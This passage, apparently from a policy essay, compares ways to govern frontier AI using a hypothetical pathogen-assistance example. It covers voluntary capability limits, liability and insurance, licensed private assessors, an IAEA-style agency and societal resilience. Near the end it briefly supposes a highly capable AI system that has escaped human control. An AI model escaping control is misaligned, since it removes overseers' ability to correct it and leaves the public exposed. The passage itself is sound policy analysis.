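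Developers would lose less by waiting if their competitors waited too. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limits based on perplexity would also fail to address the pathogen problem, since two models that predict text equally well can differ in how much they help a novice in a laboratory.

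Developers also face a legal obstacle. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four of them, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors. A law could permit such agreements, but then the government would have to make sure the companies weren't using them to raise prices. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but argued that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow", a view the evidence so far supports.

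### Liability

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no official understands its product. Liability therefore uses the company's own knowledge, which regulators often lack. It also leaves decisions to judges and juries, who as a group are hard for an industry or a president to control.

Liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose the developer in the pathogen case could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt. A 1 in 100 chance of losing that much would cost it $200 million on average, less than the $500 million it would lose by waiting, so it would still release the model. The average cost would be even lower if victims couldn't always prove which model had helped the attacker. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave both problems as reasons to regulate dangers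 in advance.

Compulsory insurance could help. If the law required $60 billion of cover, an insurer that knew what the testers had found would charge at least $600 million for the extra risk, and the company would save money by waiting. But the company would have an obvious reason not to tell the insurer about those findings. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. This could make companies more careful before a catastrophe happened, although no court has tested the idea on frontier AI.

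The threat of large damages doesn't always prevent disasters, even when the company can pay. BP's managers chose a series of risky shortcuts to save time before the Deepwater Horizon spill, which cost the company roughly $65 billion. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the hardest part of OpenAI's blueprint to define. Liability is most useful as an addition to inspection, since a court usually learns of a danger only after someone has been hurt.

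### A market in private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's targets, and the government would take away the licences of any that missed them.

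The July FRONTIER text is close to this idea. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensed assessors can adapt as AI changes, while detailed standards in a law would go out of date. Private assessors could also pay salaries that the civil service can't. But ARI points out that a market of independent assessors doesn't exist yet, and wants the government to do the first assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent.

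The larger problem is that the government can't punish failures it doesn't detect. Suppose the developer pays its assessor $20 million a year, and the assessor would lose $200 million if its licence were revoked. If the assessor reports the pathogen problem, it could lose the contract, whereas keeping quiet carries a 1 in 100 chance of losing the licence, an average loss of $2 million. Many assessors would report the danger anyway out of honesty, but the market wouldn't reward them for it. The July text would also protect assessors from nearly all lawsuits. Few firms might take the work without this immunity, since one mistake could bankrupt them, but the immunity also gives them even less to lose from being lenient.

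Hadfield and Clark's plan is more promising for frequent harms, such as fraud or leaks of personal data, because a government could compare different regulators' records on them within a year or two.

### An international agency

If the pathogen spread, it would reach people outside the country that let the company release the model. An international agency could consider the harm to people in every country, and no single president could dismiss its head. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an equivalent for superintelligence in 2023. Sanders and Casar would make international agreements a goal of American policy.

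The IAEA's record is mixed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while passing inspections of the sites it had declared. Governments then agreed on stronger inspections, but each could decide whether to accept them. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and later tested nuclear weapons. The IAEA also has a duty to promote nuclear energy, so an AI agency modelled on it could begin with the same conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission had.

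In the pathogen case, international inspectors would learn of the danger only if the developer's government had given them access to unreleased models. The White House's attempt in September to keep new models from Britain's testers suggests that such access would be hard to get even for allies. The agency also couldn't stop the release by itself. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can each veto action there.

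An agency could more realistically check compliance with a narrow agreement, such as a limit on the size of training runs, because large data centres are hard to hide. Each government would gain something, since it could slow its own companies with less fear that foreign ones would overtake them. But finished models would be harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because a model is a file that someone can copy in secret.

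### Preparing for a release that goes wrong

Every measure discussed so far depends on someone noticing the danger or on the developer fearing the consequences. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, there may be time to prepare.

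Resilience against the novice with the pathogen could mean that companies selling synthetic DNA check what customers order, hospitals notice an unusual illness early, and factories can produce a vaccine quickly. None of these measures requires anyone to learn what the developer's testers found. They also help against natural epidemics and attacks by human experts, so the money isn't wasted if the AI danger turns out to be exaggerated.

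Good preparation can change whether the release should be delayed. If it halved both the chance of an outbreak and the harm from one, the expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $250 million, still more than the $100 million the public would lose from waiting a month. If it cut the expected harm by more than nine-tenths, the public would be better off without the delay.

The benefits of resilience are spread over everyone, so on Olson's argument few people will lobby for its budget. Much of the work would also fall to public health and cybersecurity agencies, which can lack money and expertise just as an AI regulator can. And preparation for epidemics and cyberattacks might do little against a highly capable system that had escaped human control. But resilience can still save lives after a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, for example by having hospitals ready for an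 outbreak, when permits, assessors and emergency orders can no longer take the weights back.
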